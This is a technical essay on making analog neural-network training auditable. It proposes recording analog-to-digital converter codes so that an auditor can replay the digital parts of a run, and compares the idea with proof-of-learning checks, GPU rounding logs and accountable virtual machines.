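# Recording converter outputs to make analog training replayable in the digital domain

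## Why can analog training not be repeated exactly, and what would recording change?

An analog computer represents numbers by physical magnitudes such as voltages and currents, while a digital computer uses binary digits. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) links renewed interest in analog machines to artificial intelligence's growing demand for energy-efficient computing. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices by vectors. An analog accelerator does this with currents, charges or light, and digital circuits do the rest. The advantage is that the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay where the multiplication happens instead of moving between memory and processor. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) cites gains in energy efficiency of tens to hundreds of times. The models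 used in analog training research are still small. The largest in that paper has about 123 million parameters and was trained in a simulator, and most earlier studies stopped at a few million.

Physical quantities fluctuate, so the same training step on the same chip never gives exactly the same numbers twice. Engineers can accept this, since a network tolerates some noise. It is a bigger problem for an outsider who wants to check a finished run, because the main proposals for such checks rely on repeating part of it.

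### Why an auditor would repeat part of a run

The *trainer* runs the training, and the *auditor* checks it. The auditor might act for a customer who paid for a model, or for a government that wants to enforce an agreed limit on training. In either case, the auditor can see little from outside, because a run that breaks a rule uses the same chips as a run that follows it and differs at most in code and data.

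Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way around this for large runs. Firmware on the chips takes snapshots of the weights in memory at random moments and keeps a short digital fingerprint of each. The trainer separately keeps a *training transcript*, which contains the run's settings and random seed, the training data in order, and intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The auditor then has to verify that training according to the transcript produces the weights in the snapshots.

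Shavit gives four reasons why simply rerunning the training is not a workable check. The trainer will not want to reveal data and weights. The check would take as much computing as the original run. Hardware noise makes even two repetitions of the same updates drift apart. And a dishonest trainer might construct a false transcript that ends at the right snapshot. To reduce the computing and allow for the noise, Shavit uses a method from earlier work on "proof of learning". The auditor picks two checkpoints k steps apart, W(i) and W(i+k), starts from W(i), repeats the k steps with the stated data, and obtains W′(i+k). The segment passes if the distance ‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ is below a small tolerance ε. For confidentiality, the check runs on a cluster that both sides trust.

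This partial re-running is now a standard part of plans for verifying international agreements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that it needs one to five years of development. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifies it as "requires R&D" but counts it among the mechanisms that a treaty would need most. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, bases an architecture on it, in which the trainer first commits to the records and the auditor later re-executes a random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 0.1% of the records are false, about 2,300 checks are enough to find one with 90% probability, however large the run is.

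The tolerance ε is a weakness because a cheat can also use any error it allows for honest noise. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that attackers have forged proofs of learning by exploiting these errors. Cankaya wants exact replay because, if honest outputs can vary, the variation can carry hidden information out of a monitored data centre.

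On digital hardware, repeated runs differ mainly because of the order of additions. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a different sum, and different chips divide the work differently. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme that replays intervals of digital training, therefore allows for small differences between the results of an honest trainer and an honest auditor. But engineers can remove this kind of variation. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, reproduced all 2,100 tested steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the main runs, this made training steps 9 to 11% slower. The same solution isn't available for analog training, because software can fix the order of additions but not the exact value of a current.

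### One training step on an analog machine

A training step has four parts. In the *forward pass*, each layer multiplies its input vector x by its weight matrix W, giving y = Wx, then applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. A loss function measures the error between the network's final output and the correct answer. The *backward pass* sends error signals δ back through the layers by multiplying them by the transposed matrices, Wᵀδ. The third part combines the inputs and error signals into the *weight gradient*, the direction in which each weight should change. For a batch of B examples, the gradient is the average of the products δxᵀ. In the *update*, an optimizer uses the gradient to change the weights.

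In Wu and colleagues' design, the forward and backward products are analog, and the weight gradient and the optimizer are digital. Other machines divide the analog and digital work differently, but this design is a good standard case.

The analog products are computed in a *crossbar array*, a grid of wires with a small device at each crossing that stores one weight as its conductance. Voltages on the rows represent the input vector. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to voltage times conductance, and by Kirchhoff's law, the currents in a column add up, so each column gives one entry of the matrix-vector product. Conductances cannot be negative, so the machine subtracts the response of a reference array to obtain signed weights.

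Converters connect the array to the digital circuits. A *digital-to-analog converter* (DAC) turns each input number into a voltage or pulse. An *analog-to-digital converter* (ADC) turns each column current back into a number. It divides its range into equal intervals and outputs an integer, the *converter code*, for the nearest level; signals beyond the range get the lowest or highest code. The distance between two adjacent codes is the *step* of the converter. Wu and colleagues simulate 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs, so each reading is one of 512 possible codes. They write the whole operation as

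y = s · C · ADC( (Ŵ − Ŵ₀) · DAC(x/C) + ξ )

where Ŵ holds the conductances, Ŵ₀ the reference conductances, and ξ the noise of the circuit. C is a scale that fits the input to the DAC's range, and they set it to the largest absolute value in x. The factor s translates conductances into weights.

Updates go the other way, from digital to analog. Electrical pulses raise or lower a conductance by a minimum amount Δw, and most updates are smaller than that. A digital buffer H therefore accumulates the updates for each weight until they amount to at least one pulse. The number of pulses is H/(s·Δw), truncated to a whole number. The machine then applies the pulses without checking the result. Real devices respond unevenly, for example more strongly to pulses in one direction than in the other, so the conductance ends up close to its target but not exactly at it. The next gradient is computed from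 these slightly wrong, unmeasured weights.

### Where the noise comes from

*Noise-Adaptive Analog-Digital Preconditioning* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies five sources of error along the signal path: the limited precision of the DAC, noise on the input voltages, errors in the programmed conductances, noise on the output currents, and the limited precision of the ADC. It describes each reading of a programmed array as the intended matrix plus a persistent discrepancy and a fluctuation that changes from one reading to the next. Averaging many readings reduces the fluctuation but not the discrepancy, which is in the conductances themselves.

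For an auditor, whether an error repeats matters more than its size. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) ranks programming errors and converter errors above all other noise in their effect on a network. But rounding alone in a converter is repeatable, because the same signal gives the same code. A programming error is also repeatable, as long as nobody rewrites the device and the auditor uses the same chip. A second chip has its own programming errors, so its results would differ from the first chip's even if neither had any noise. On the same chip, exact repetition is prevented mostly by fresh noise on voltages and currents, which accuracy studies can often treat as minor.

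In phase-change memory, a common way of storing analog weights, the conductance also drifts downward over time, fluctuates around its resting value and depends on the ambient temperature. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes devices that considerably reduce drift and read noise but do not eliminate them. According to *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025), read noise depends on the conductance and on how long the circuit integrates the current, and it combines nonlinearly with voltage drops along the wires and rounding in the ADC. Such models predict the spread of the readings well, but to calculate the noise in a particular reading afterwards, an auditor would need to know the exact state of every device at that moment.

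Very little noise is enough to prevent an exact repetition. This illustrative calculation, not a published result, assumes that the fresh noise in each reading is independent and Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ converter steps, and that the signal is equally likely to lie anywhere between two code boundaries. For small σ, two readings of the same signal then give different codes with a probability of about 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ. If σ is 0.01, which would require excellent hardware, about 1.1% of the readings change on repetition. A product with 512 outputs is repeated exactly only if all 512 readings agree, which has a probability of 0.9887^512, or 0.3%. A single training step of a language model contains many thousands of such products.

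### How one converter code spreads

Suppose a repetition matches the original run except for one reading, which is one code higher. The digital circuits multiply the code by s and C and pass the result through the nonlinear function. This function can remove the difference, for instance if it returns zero for every negative input. Otherwise, one entry of the next layer's input changes. That entry drives a whole row of the next crossbar, so every column current shifts a little, and some cross a code boundary. If the entry is the largest in the vector, the scale C also changes, and with it every voltage that the DACs produce.

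The difference directly affects the weight gradient, which contains the product of each input entry with each error signal. One altered entry therefore changes a full column of the gradient, which is computed in digital arithmetic much finer than a converter step. The optimizer passes this change on to the buffer H. Most pulse counts stay the same at first because the machine applies only whole pulses. But the buffer keeps the fractions, so eventually some weight gets its pulse one step earlier or later than in the original run, and from then on the two runs have physically different weights.

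Experiments on digital networks show that such a small difference can change which solution training reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect* (2025), Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues trained a network to a certain point, made two copies, perturbed one, and then trained both deterministically on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training reliably led the copies to different solutions, meaning that the loss rises along the straight line between their final weights. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same result for a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷.

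The effect weakens quickly as training proceeds, and Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the weights does not grow exponentially, even though the comparison with chaotic systems might suggest it would. This may make it somewhat safer to compare a late segment of an analog run within a tolerance, but it does not help an exact comparison, because two networks can settle into the same solution and still differ in nearly every weight. Analog noise also enters at every step, whereas these experiments perturb the network once.

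Comparing final weights has a more basic problem. In Wu and colleagues' machine, the working weights exist only as conductances. Reading them out means sending a current through an ADC, so even the checkpoint the auditor wants to compare is a noisy measurement.

### The analog core as an outside source of input

A program that reads a thermometer will not give the same output tomorrow, but its arithmetic is deterministic, so anyone who has the list of temperatures can recompute everything the program did with them. Analog training can be replayed in the same way if we treat the *analog core*, the part of the chip that computes with physical quantities, as an instrument outside the computer. The original run records each converter code as it leaves the ADC. The replay repeats the digital steps and inserts the recorded codes wherever the original run used the analog core.

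This is *replay*, which differs from *re-execution*, where the whole computation is done again and the results are compared. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for keeping evidence about the runs of AI agents, makes a similar distinction. Running a live model again may give a different answer, but the system's "mocked" mode is deterministic because it substitutes the stored answers. The *converter record* is the stored sequence of codes and anything else the replay needs.

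For the machine described above, the boundary runs as follows.

| Part of the training step | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| Scaling the inputs and rounding them for the DACs | Recomputes it |
| The product in the crossbar, including its conversion by the ADC | Takes the codes from the record |
| Nonlinear functions, loss and other digital work between the layers | Recomputes it |
| Weight gradient, optimizer, buffer and pulse counts | Recomputes it |
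| The change in conductance that the pulses cause | Takes it on trust |

The ADC is the natural boundary because no number exists before it, and everything after it is ordinary digital arithmetic. On the digital side, the auditor can now replace the tolerance with an exact, bit-for-bit match, including every input the trainer's machine should have sent to the crossbar and every pulse it should have fired. A successful replay does not confirm the analog multiplication, so the auditor must assume that the codes came from the analog core, that the core received those inputs, and that it held roughly the weights the pulses should have produced.

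Replay works only if the digital side is deterministic. According to Cankaya, exact recomputation of a digital workload depends on the chip model, the weights in their exact format, the way the work is split across chips, the software versions, and the batch size. Srivastava and colleagues also needed recorded rounding choices to recompute across different types of graphics processor. An analog machine's digital circuits raise the same issues, and recording converter codes does not solve them.

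### Fixing the record in advance

A record is of little use if the trainer can edit it after learning what the auditor will check. Cryptographic tools can expose such edits. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value that a public function computes from data of any length. Changing one bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and with a good function nobody can find other data with the same hash. A *commitment* is a short value that fixes data without revealing it. The trainer gives the commitment to the auditor during the run and later opens it by revealing the data, which the auditor checks against the commitment. A hash can serve as a commitment if the trainer hashes the data together with a secret random number, so that nobody can test guesses about the data by hashing them.

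A *Merkle tree* extends this to many items. Each leaf is the hash of one item, and each node above is the hash of its children, up to a single root that commits to all the items. To prove that an item belongs to the tree, the trainer shows the item and the few hashes that link it to the root. Srivastava and colleagues use these trees to settle disputes between a trainer and an auditor. Both build a tree over the checkpoints and compare roots. If the roots differ, they binary-search the tree for the first checkpoint on which they disagree. Srivastava and colleagues note that the method always fails if honest runs produce different weights, because the hashes then differ too. Plain re-execution of analog training has this problem, but replay from recorded codes avoids it, provided the checkpoints consist of digital values such as the buffers and pulse counts.

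Recording also narrows the possible causes of a mismatch. Cankaya describes an "attribution problem" in which a failed check may come from fraud, a flipped bit or a bug in the auditor's own software, and a trainer who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear from being caught. Without a recording, analog noise would always give the trainer such an excuse, because it makes every re-execution fail. A replay uses the recorded noise, so the remaining possible causes are a digital fault, incomplete information about the set-up or a false statement by the trainer, and the parties can investigate each of these.

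Replay can succeed even when the recorded codes are wrong. An honest trainer may faithfully record wrong codes caused by a stuck bit in a converter or a column of devices that has drifted badly. A dishonest trainer may invent codes, compute the digital steps from them, and commit to the result. Replay succeeds in both cases, and telling them apart takes evidence about the analog core, which the digital recomputation cannot supply.

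### Published work on this scheme

A search of the preprint server arXiv in late 2026 found no system that records converter outputs to verify training. The search did not cover patents, news or the wider web, and a chip maker could well log converter codes for calibration or debugging without publishing this. Of the related work it found, *ReplayAudit* and *OVIG* check digital training, and *ODIN-Based CPU-GPU Architecture with Replay-Driven Simulation and Emulation* (2026) has the most similar mechanism. In that paper, engineers record the signals at the edge of a graphics processor and replay them in the same clock cycles to debug the rest of the chip without a live component on the other side. The replay is meant to find design errors, and nobody in that setting has a reason to forge the recording.

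The literature on analog hardware treats noise as a threat to accuracy. Wu and colleagues ask whether a model still learns despite noise, and Shah and colleagues ask whether a solver still converges. Scher and Thiergart expect partial re-running to remain relevant if AI development changes course, though with different implementation details. Analog training would be a hard test of that expectation, and recording converter outputs is one candidate for those details. The search found no published demonstration of this on a working analog machine, so the case for it rests on combining results from separate fields.

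## How have recorded choices made other computations repeatable?

Most of what a computer does follows from its program and starting state. Record-and-replay systems recompute that part and save only the rest, which includes data from outside, such as keystrokes, network packets and clock readings, and the timing of interrupts. An interrupt is a signal a device sends when it needs the processor to respond. It can arrive between any two instructions, and the program may take a different path if it arrives slightly earlier, so the recorder saves the exact instruction at which each interrupt arrived. It does not need to save reads from the hard disk, because the replay starts from a copy of the same disk and repeats every write to it.

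Engineers have studied replay for decades, usually for debugging, where whoever makes the recording wants it to be accurate. An auditor cannot assume that the recording is honest. Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues pointed out in *Accountable Virtual Machines* (2010) that a machine can record false information so that the replay looks correct. They combined replay with a log that the machine's operator cannot secretly rewrite.

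### A log for parties who distrust each other

In Haeberlen and colleagues' scenario, an operator runs agreed software on a machine that the auditor can observe only through the messages it sends. The software runs inside a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer. A program called the monitor controls the simulation, receives every input and keeps the log. The auditor has a reference copy of the virtual machine. By their definition, the operator's machine is correct if the reference copy, started in the same state and given the same network inputs, can produce the same network outputs.

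The log is a *hash chain*. Entry i has a sequence number sᵢ, a type tᵢ and a content cᵢ, and the monitor adds the hash

hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ ‖ sᵢ ‖ tᵢ ‖ H(cᵢ) )

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins pieces of data end to end. Each hash depends on the one before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. The monitor attaches an *authenticator* to every outgoing message, consisting of the sequence number, the current hash and a digital signature on both. The recipient keeps it. From then on, the operator is bound to the whole log up to that point without having sent any of it. If the operator later alters an entry, or shows different logs to different people, the hashes stop matching an authenticator that carries the operator's own signature. The other parties sign their messages too, which prevents the operator from inventing network inputs.

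The auditor downloads a segment of the log and a snapshot of the virtual machine's state at the start of the segment. After checking the hashes and signatures, the auditor starts the reference machine from the snapshot, feeds in each recorded input at the instruction recorded for it, and compares the outputs. If there is any discrepancy, the log and the authenticators are evidence that a third party can check by repeating the replay. Nobody has to trust the monitor, because if the operator tampers with it and the machine then sends messages that the agreed software could not have sent, no log entries will make the replay succeed.

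Replay takes about as long as the original run. A log covering 2,216 seconds took 1,977 seconds to replay, because the replay could skip idle time. For long computations, Haeberlen and colleagues therefore suggest *spot checks*, in which the auditor replays only some of the segments between snapshots. Each check has a fixed overhead because the auditor must first fetch a snapshot, and in a test with a database server, every snapshot contained about 530 MB of memory. Spot checks can also miss a fault that permanently changes the machine's state in an unchecked segment, since all later segments then replay correctly from the wrong state. *ReplayAudit* describes the same problem in training, where the steps after a falsified one can each be computed correctly from altered weights.

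### What replay caught, and forged local inputs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested the system on the online shooting game Counterstrike. They downloaded 26 cheats from discussion forums and concluded that replay would expose all of them, because each must be installed inside the virtual machine, where it makes the run diverge from the reference copy. They played games using four of the cheats, and the audits correctly distinguished the cheaters from the honest players.

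At least four of the 26 cheats would be detectable however a programmer implemented them. For example, no sequence of inputs allows a player of the unmodified game to fire after running out of ammunition, so replay would always expose unlimited ammunition. The other cheats could in principle be reimplemented in a way that replay would not detect. An *aimbot*, which aims the player's weapon automatically, is detectable when it modifies the game, but a cheater could run it outside the virtual machine and send fake mouse movements through the USB port. Haeberlen and colleagues also imagine a second computer that watches the screen through a camera and types with a robot arm. In either case, the log would contain inputs that a very good player might have produced, and the replay would succeed. They note that an audit accepts any behaviour that suitable inputs can produce in the reference machine,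 and that it cannot verify inputs that did not come over the network.

One proposed remedy for fake input events is a keyboard or mouse that signs each event before the computer receives it. Signing should take little computation because these devices produce few events. It would stop software from faking events, but the keyboard would also sign keystrokes made by a robot arm.

A converter code is a local input of this kind, since no second party sees the current that produced it. Replay can expose a skipped weight update, as it can expose a player firing without ammunition, because the skip contradicts the digital rules whatever the codes are. An invented code would go undetected, like a faked mouse movement, because the replay takes the codes as given. Signing the codes is also harder than signing keyboard input, since an accelerator's converters produce readings far faster than any keyboard.

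The overhead of recording was acceptable. The game's frame rate fell by 13%, and the log grew by about 8 MB per minute, or 148 MB per hour after compression. Most of the information needed for replay was the exact timing of events. The log's size depended heavily on how often the program read inputs from outside. When the players switched on the game's frame-rate limit, the game waited between frames by reading the clock repeatedly, and the log grew 18 times as fast. Haeberlen and colleagues solved this by making the monitor delay repeated clock reads, by a fraction of a millisecond at first and by up to 5 milliseconds in a long wait. Training on an analog accelerator also requires constant outside readings, in every layer of every step, but nobody can reduce their number because they are the results of the multiplications.

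### Recording which way a number was rounded

The closest precedent in machine learning is the *rounding log* of Srivastava and colleagues. Their auditor repeats the training on a different type of graphics processor (GPU), which adds numbers in a different order and so gets slightly different sums. To remove the differences, the trainer and the auditor both compute each layer in 64-bit numbers and round the result to 32 bits. Their results usually differ only in digits that the rounding discards. Rounding fails to remove the difference when the two results lie on either side of the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, because one is then rounded up and the other down.

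An example from the paper shows this with shorter numbers, computed in 32 bits and rounded to 16. Suppose the trainer adds 10.02, 13.162813 (shortened here) and 0.2 in that order, and the auditor adds the 0.2 before the 13.162813. The trainer gets 23.3828144 and the auditor gets 23.3828125. The neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 23.375 and 23.390625, with a midpoint of exactly 23.3828125. The trainer's sum is just above the midpoint, so it rounds up to 23.390625. The auditor's sum is on the midpoint, and the tie-breaking rule rounds it down to 23.375. Rounding has made the difference some 8,000 times larger, from about 0.000002 to about 0.016.

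The trainer records "up" for this value in the rounding log. The auditor computes 23.3828125, sees that entry, and also rounds up. Both continue with 23.390625, so no difference carries into later steps.

However, the auditor must not copy every rounding direction. Suppose the trainer gets 23.3750019 and rounds down to 23.375, while the auditor gets 23.3749981 and rounds up to 23.375. Their results already agree, but if the auditor copied "down", it would get the next lower number, 23.359375. The trainer therefore writes "ignore" for values close to a representable number and records a direction only when the distance from the rounded result exceeds a threshold τ. This distance is at most half the spacing between neighbouring representable numbers. Srivastava and colleagues set the threshold separately for each type of operation, at 0.305 of the spacing for convolutions, which add many products,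 and 0.499 for normalisation layers, where GPUs hardly differ. The method requires an upper bound on how far two GPUs can differ on the same operation, and the bound must be smaller than the spacing.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the method by training the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million parameters) from scratch and fine-tuning the language model GPT-2 (117 million) on Shakespeare, using three types of Nvidia GPU: the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. The trainer and auditor finished with identical weights in every pairing. When the auditor rounded without using the log, their weights diverged.

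At one byte per entry, the log for a single GPT-2 step takes 92 MB. Since an entry has only three possible values, five fit into one byte, which reduces the log to 22 MB, and ordinary file compression brings it to 20 MB. A GPT-2 step took the trainer 11 seconds instead of 8 and the auditor 13.5 seconds. Across both models, unoptimised code slowed the trainer by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Cryptographic proofs of correct training are much slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a proof system that needed 22 minutes for one training step of an image network on 16 pictures, where their method needed about 6 seconds.

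In an average GPT-2 step, the auditor used only about 21 of the log's roughly 92 million entries to correct its values, or about one in four million. The paper gives the share as 0.000009%, which is smaller than its own counts imply. As an illustration, a list of these 21 corrections would take about 75 bytes, with 27 bits for each position and one for the direction. The trainer cannot write this short list because the corrections depend on which GPU the auditor will use. Srivastava and colleagues suggest shrinking the log by predicting which results will differ. They also found that coarser rounding, with the last five bits of each 32-bit number set to zero, made corrections unnecessary in their tests.

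The log lets honest parties get identical weights, so the binary search through the checkpoint hashes works. Srivastava and colleagues adapt this search from a "verification game" that other researchers designed for blockchains. It finds two consecutive checkpoints where the hashes match at the first and differ at the second, which takes about 20 rounds for a million checkpoints. A judge with little computing power then repeats only the training between these two checkpoints and decides who is right. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The judge also protects honest trainers, because an auditor who claims that the training was wrong must show where.

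A trainer could write false directions into the log, but each of them moves a value only to a neighbouring 32-bit number.

### Recording which experts a model chose

A coarser kind of recorded choice is already used in training language models. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Reinforcement learning usually uses one program to generate answers and another to compute weight updates from them. Tiny numerical differences between the two programs can change which experts the router chooses. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training framework, this can make training collapse. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) presents a remedy called Rollout Routing Replay, in which the generating program records the chosen experts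 and the training program uses the same ones instead of choosing again.

*Miles v0.1* stores one 32-bit integer for each chosen expert, per layer and token. For example, a text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 48 layers and 8 chosen experts per layer needs about 1.5 MB. The training program still computes each expert's weight itself, so its results differ slightly from those of the generating program. The match is close enough for stable training but would not satisfy an auditor who compares hashes. The technique shows that it can be worthwhile to record only the points where a tiny difference becomes a large one. An auditor who wants exact results from a crossbar, however, needs a record of every converter code, because each one enters the digital computation as a number.

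### Calculating the rounding instead of recording it

Digital rounding doesn't have to be recorded if both parties perform the same operations in the same order. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They fixed the order of the data and of every sum within and between GPUs. An auditor can repeat any step of the run on one ordinary machine, even one with a different brand of chip, and get the same bits. However, training on the full cluster ran about five times slower than with optimised standard software.

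Another approach is to leave the GPU at full speed and work out its rounding afterwards. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), who include two of the rounding log's inventors, object in *Hawkeye* to the storage that the log requires. They fed chosen numbers into the matrix-multiplication circuits of Nvidia GPUs to find the order in which the circuits add, how many digits they keep and how they round. In one generation of chips, for instance, the circuit adds the first eight products to the running total and then the next eight, while in a later generation it adds all sixteen at once. A program that follows these rules on an ordinary processor reproduced 100,000 random products of small matrices with every bit correct. They left complete models to future work.

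In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) emulated the parts of a language model, including functions such as exponentials, which GPUs approximate with built-in tables. (Inference means running a trained model.) For one such function, Cankaya recorded the result for every possible 32-bit input in a 4 GB table. On a 4,000-token text, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values in the model's attention block, which relates the tokens to one another. It also reproduced a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

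In Cankaya's experiments, standard inference software gave identical results on every repetition when the hardware model, the software and the shape of the workload stayed the same. The only true nondeterminism came from *atomic additions*, in which parallel threads add to the same memory cell in the order they finish. Other variation only appears random, and arises because the software changes the order of addition when, for example, the number of texts processed together changes. The trainer or operator therefore has to record this batch size, which is one integer per pass through the model. The other information needed for exact recomputation hardly changes during operation. This is far less data than the 92 million entries in the rounding log, because it records the cause of the rounding and the auditor calculates the effects. A false batch size also tends to be detectable because it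 produces mismatched bits, although some batch sizes produce identical results.

Cankaya did not test training. Some backward-pass programs use atomic additions, so emulating training exactly would require using the existing deterministic alternatives.

### Why nobody can calculate physical noise afterwards

A rounding error depends only on the numbers and the circuit, so anyone who knows both can calculate it later. Digital circuits also restore each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every stage, so small electrical differences between transistors don't affect the result. Cankaya found that results from different cards of the same GPU model matched in every bit. Results from two crossbars of the same design would not match, because electrical differences between the crossbars affect what they compute.

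Noise in a current leaves no trace, so engineers cannot reconstruct it later. They can probe a crossbar with chosen inputs, as Badash and colleagues probed GPUs, but this will not show how much a particular reading deviated during an earlier training run.

Some training methods round numbers up or down at random to avoid systematic errors. Donaghy and colleagues note that such training can still be replayed exactly if the random numbers come from a *counter-based generator*, which calculates the number at position i directly from i and a secret or public starting value, the seed. An auditor then needs only the seed to regenerate the numbers. However, Srivastava and colleagues found that different GPUs produced different random numbers from the same seed when a program requested more than about 41,000 at once, so they had to generate them in smaller batches. Physical noise has no seed, so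 an auditor can reproduce its effect on a reading only if the reading was recorded.

### Which conditions analog hardware breaks

The replay method of Haeberlen and colleagues works with any inputs, however frequent or unpredictable, as long as the log contains all of them, so it can also make the digital side of analog training repeatable. The rounding log also compresses well and lets the auditor check the multiplications as well as the steps between them, but both advantages depend on conditions that analog hardware does not meet.

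Disagreements between honest parties must be rare. In the GPT-2 experiment, one value in four million needed a correction. Under the Gaussian noise model used earlier, the probability that a repeated analog reading gives a different code is about 1.13σ, where σ is the noise in converter steps. To match the GPT-2 experiment, σ would have to be about 0.0000002. Even with a σ of 0.01, disagreements would be about 50,000 times as frequent as in that experiment. Coarser rounding, which eliminated the corrections for GPUs, would not be enough, because the converter's steps would have to be 50,000 times wider and the entire range of a 9-bit converter is only 512 steps. The converter figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements on a chip.

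Each recorded choice must also have few possible values and little effect on the result. An entry in the rounding log has three possible values and can shift a number by no more than one 32-bit step, whereas a 9-bit converter code has 512 possible values and supplies the whole result of the reading. A false converter code can therefore cause a much larger error than a false rounding entry.

Most importantly, the auditor must be able to compute nearly the same value independently. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the auditor performs every multiplication and uses the log only to settle the last digit. The auditor of an analog run can calculate what the crossbar should have produced, but only from the weights that the recorded pulses were meant to create. The real conductances differ from these weights and the readings are noisy, so the result may differ from the recorded code by several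 steps. The calculation also requires the auditor to do digitally all the multiplications that the analog core was built to avoid. An auditor who skips them must accept each recorded code unchecked, as Haeberlen and colleagues' auditor accepts a recorded keystroke.

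## Which values must be recorded?

To replay an analog run, an auditor needs every number that entered the digital circuits from outside and that nobody can calculate afterwards. Most are converter codes. The full list depends on where the machine's analog part ends, what the digital part does with the results, and how the machine writes new weights. The design that Wu and colleagues simulated is a convenient example because its boundary is simple, with only the stored weights and the forward and backward products in analog. Designs that also update the weights in analog need a different list.

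### The machine and its formulas

Wu and colleagues trained five language models from scratch, with 6.8 to 123.6 million parameters, in a simulator that treats every weight as a lithium-based electrochemical memory cell. The simulated cells were fitted to measurements of real ones. The largest model has 12 blocks of layers and was trained for 5,028 updates of 491,520 tokens each. The loss on held-out text fell with model size N almost as fast as in digital training, in proportion to N^−0.231 compared with N^−0.238, but it was higher at every size.

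These results come from simulations with one random seed per model. They do not account for the energy, chip area and time that 16-bit DACs and 9-bit ADCs would require. Wu and colleagues hope to use much lower precision in future, which would also shorten each recorded code.

Besides the formula already given for the scaled product, a replay needs two more. The first describes the converter. For a signal z and a range from −R to R, divided into K equal intervals, the converter returns

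Q(z) = −R + Δ · clip( round( (z + R)/Δ ), 0, K ), with Δ = 2R/K.

Here Δ is the converter's step, and "clip" replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above K with K. The clipped integer is the converter code, and the rest of the formula turns it back into a value.

The second shows what remains in the buffer H after an update ΔW. The machine takes out N whole pulses, each worth s·Δw, and keeps the rest:

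H′ = H + ΔW, N = trunc( H′/(s·Δw) ), H_new = H′ − s·N·Δw.

The converter formula covers both kinds of converter, but the auditor can recompute all of it only for a DAC, whose input is a digital number. This recomputation must follow the same rule for ties (in this design, a value halfway between two integers goes to the even one). The input of an ADC is a current that no longer exists, so the auditor starts from the recorded integer and performs only the last step, converting that code to a value.

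### Recorded, recomputed or unknown

| Quantity | Status in a replay |
|---|---|
| Training data, their order, random seeds | Recorded once |
| Buffer, optimizer state and digital parameters at the start of the replayed segment | Recorded |
| Settings such as s, Δw, the converter ranges and the learning rate | Recorded, and again after every change |
| Scale C and the inputs to the DACs | Recomputed |
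| Conductances Ŵ and Ŵ₀, noise ξ, column currents | Unknown |
| ADC codes of every forward and backward product | Recorded |
| Outputs y, nonlinear functions, loss, error signals | Recomputed from the codes |
| Weight gradient, optimizer state, update ΔW | Recomputed |
| Pulse count N and buffer H | Recomputed |
| Actual change in conductance | Unknown |

The auditor can replay a training step without knowing any analog weights, because the weight gradient is computed only from the layer's inputs and error signals, and the pulse count only from the gradient, the optimizer's state and the buffer.

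This would change if the optimizer used *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step in proportion to its size. Wu and colleagues train without it and note that applying it directly to the analog weights would mean reading each weight back and rewriting it. Those readings would pass through an ADC, so they would need to be recorded too.

Some operations that look digital in the model's code are analog. A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, which on a digital computer only copies a row from a table. In these models, the table shares its weights with the output layer, which predicts the next token. Both use the same crossbar, but the output layer reads it in one direction and the lookup in the other. Each lookup is therefore a noisy measurement, and the same token can get slightly different numbers each time it appears. The record must include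 these readings, because without them the replay would fail at the first layer.

The reverse also occurs. The attention mechanism multiplies large matrices as well, but Wu and colleagues keep those products digital. The auditor recomputes them.

### One wrong code, followed through a step

This invented example has one layer with two inputs and two outputs. The scales s and C are 1, the DACs are exact and the buffer is empty. The weights are

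W = [[0.5, −0.25], [0.25, 0.75]],

the input is x = (1, 0.5) and the target is (0, 1). The converter's step is 0.125, and codes count up from the level for zero, so code 3 means 0.375. The error is the output minus the target, the learning rate is 0.1, and one pulse changes a weight by 0.01.

Without noise, the two currents correspond to 0.375 and 0.625, which are exactly codes 3 and 5. The boundary between codes 5 and 6 is at 0.6875. In the run, noise adds a little more than 0.0625 to the second current, so the converter returns 6 instead of 5.

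| | Without noise | Actual run |
|---|---|---|
| Converter codes | 3, 5 | 3, 6 |
| Outputs | 0.375, 0.625 | 0.375, 0.75 |
| Errors | 0.375, −0.375 | 0.375, −0.25 |
| Gradient, first row | 0.375, 0.1875 | 0.375, 0.1875 |
| Gradient, second row | −0.375, −0.1875 | −0.25, −0.125 |
| Update, second row | 0.0375, 0.01875 | 0.025, 0.0125 |
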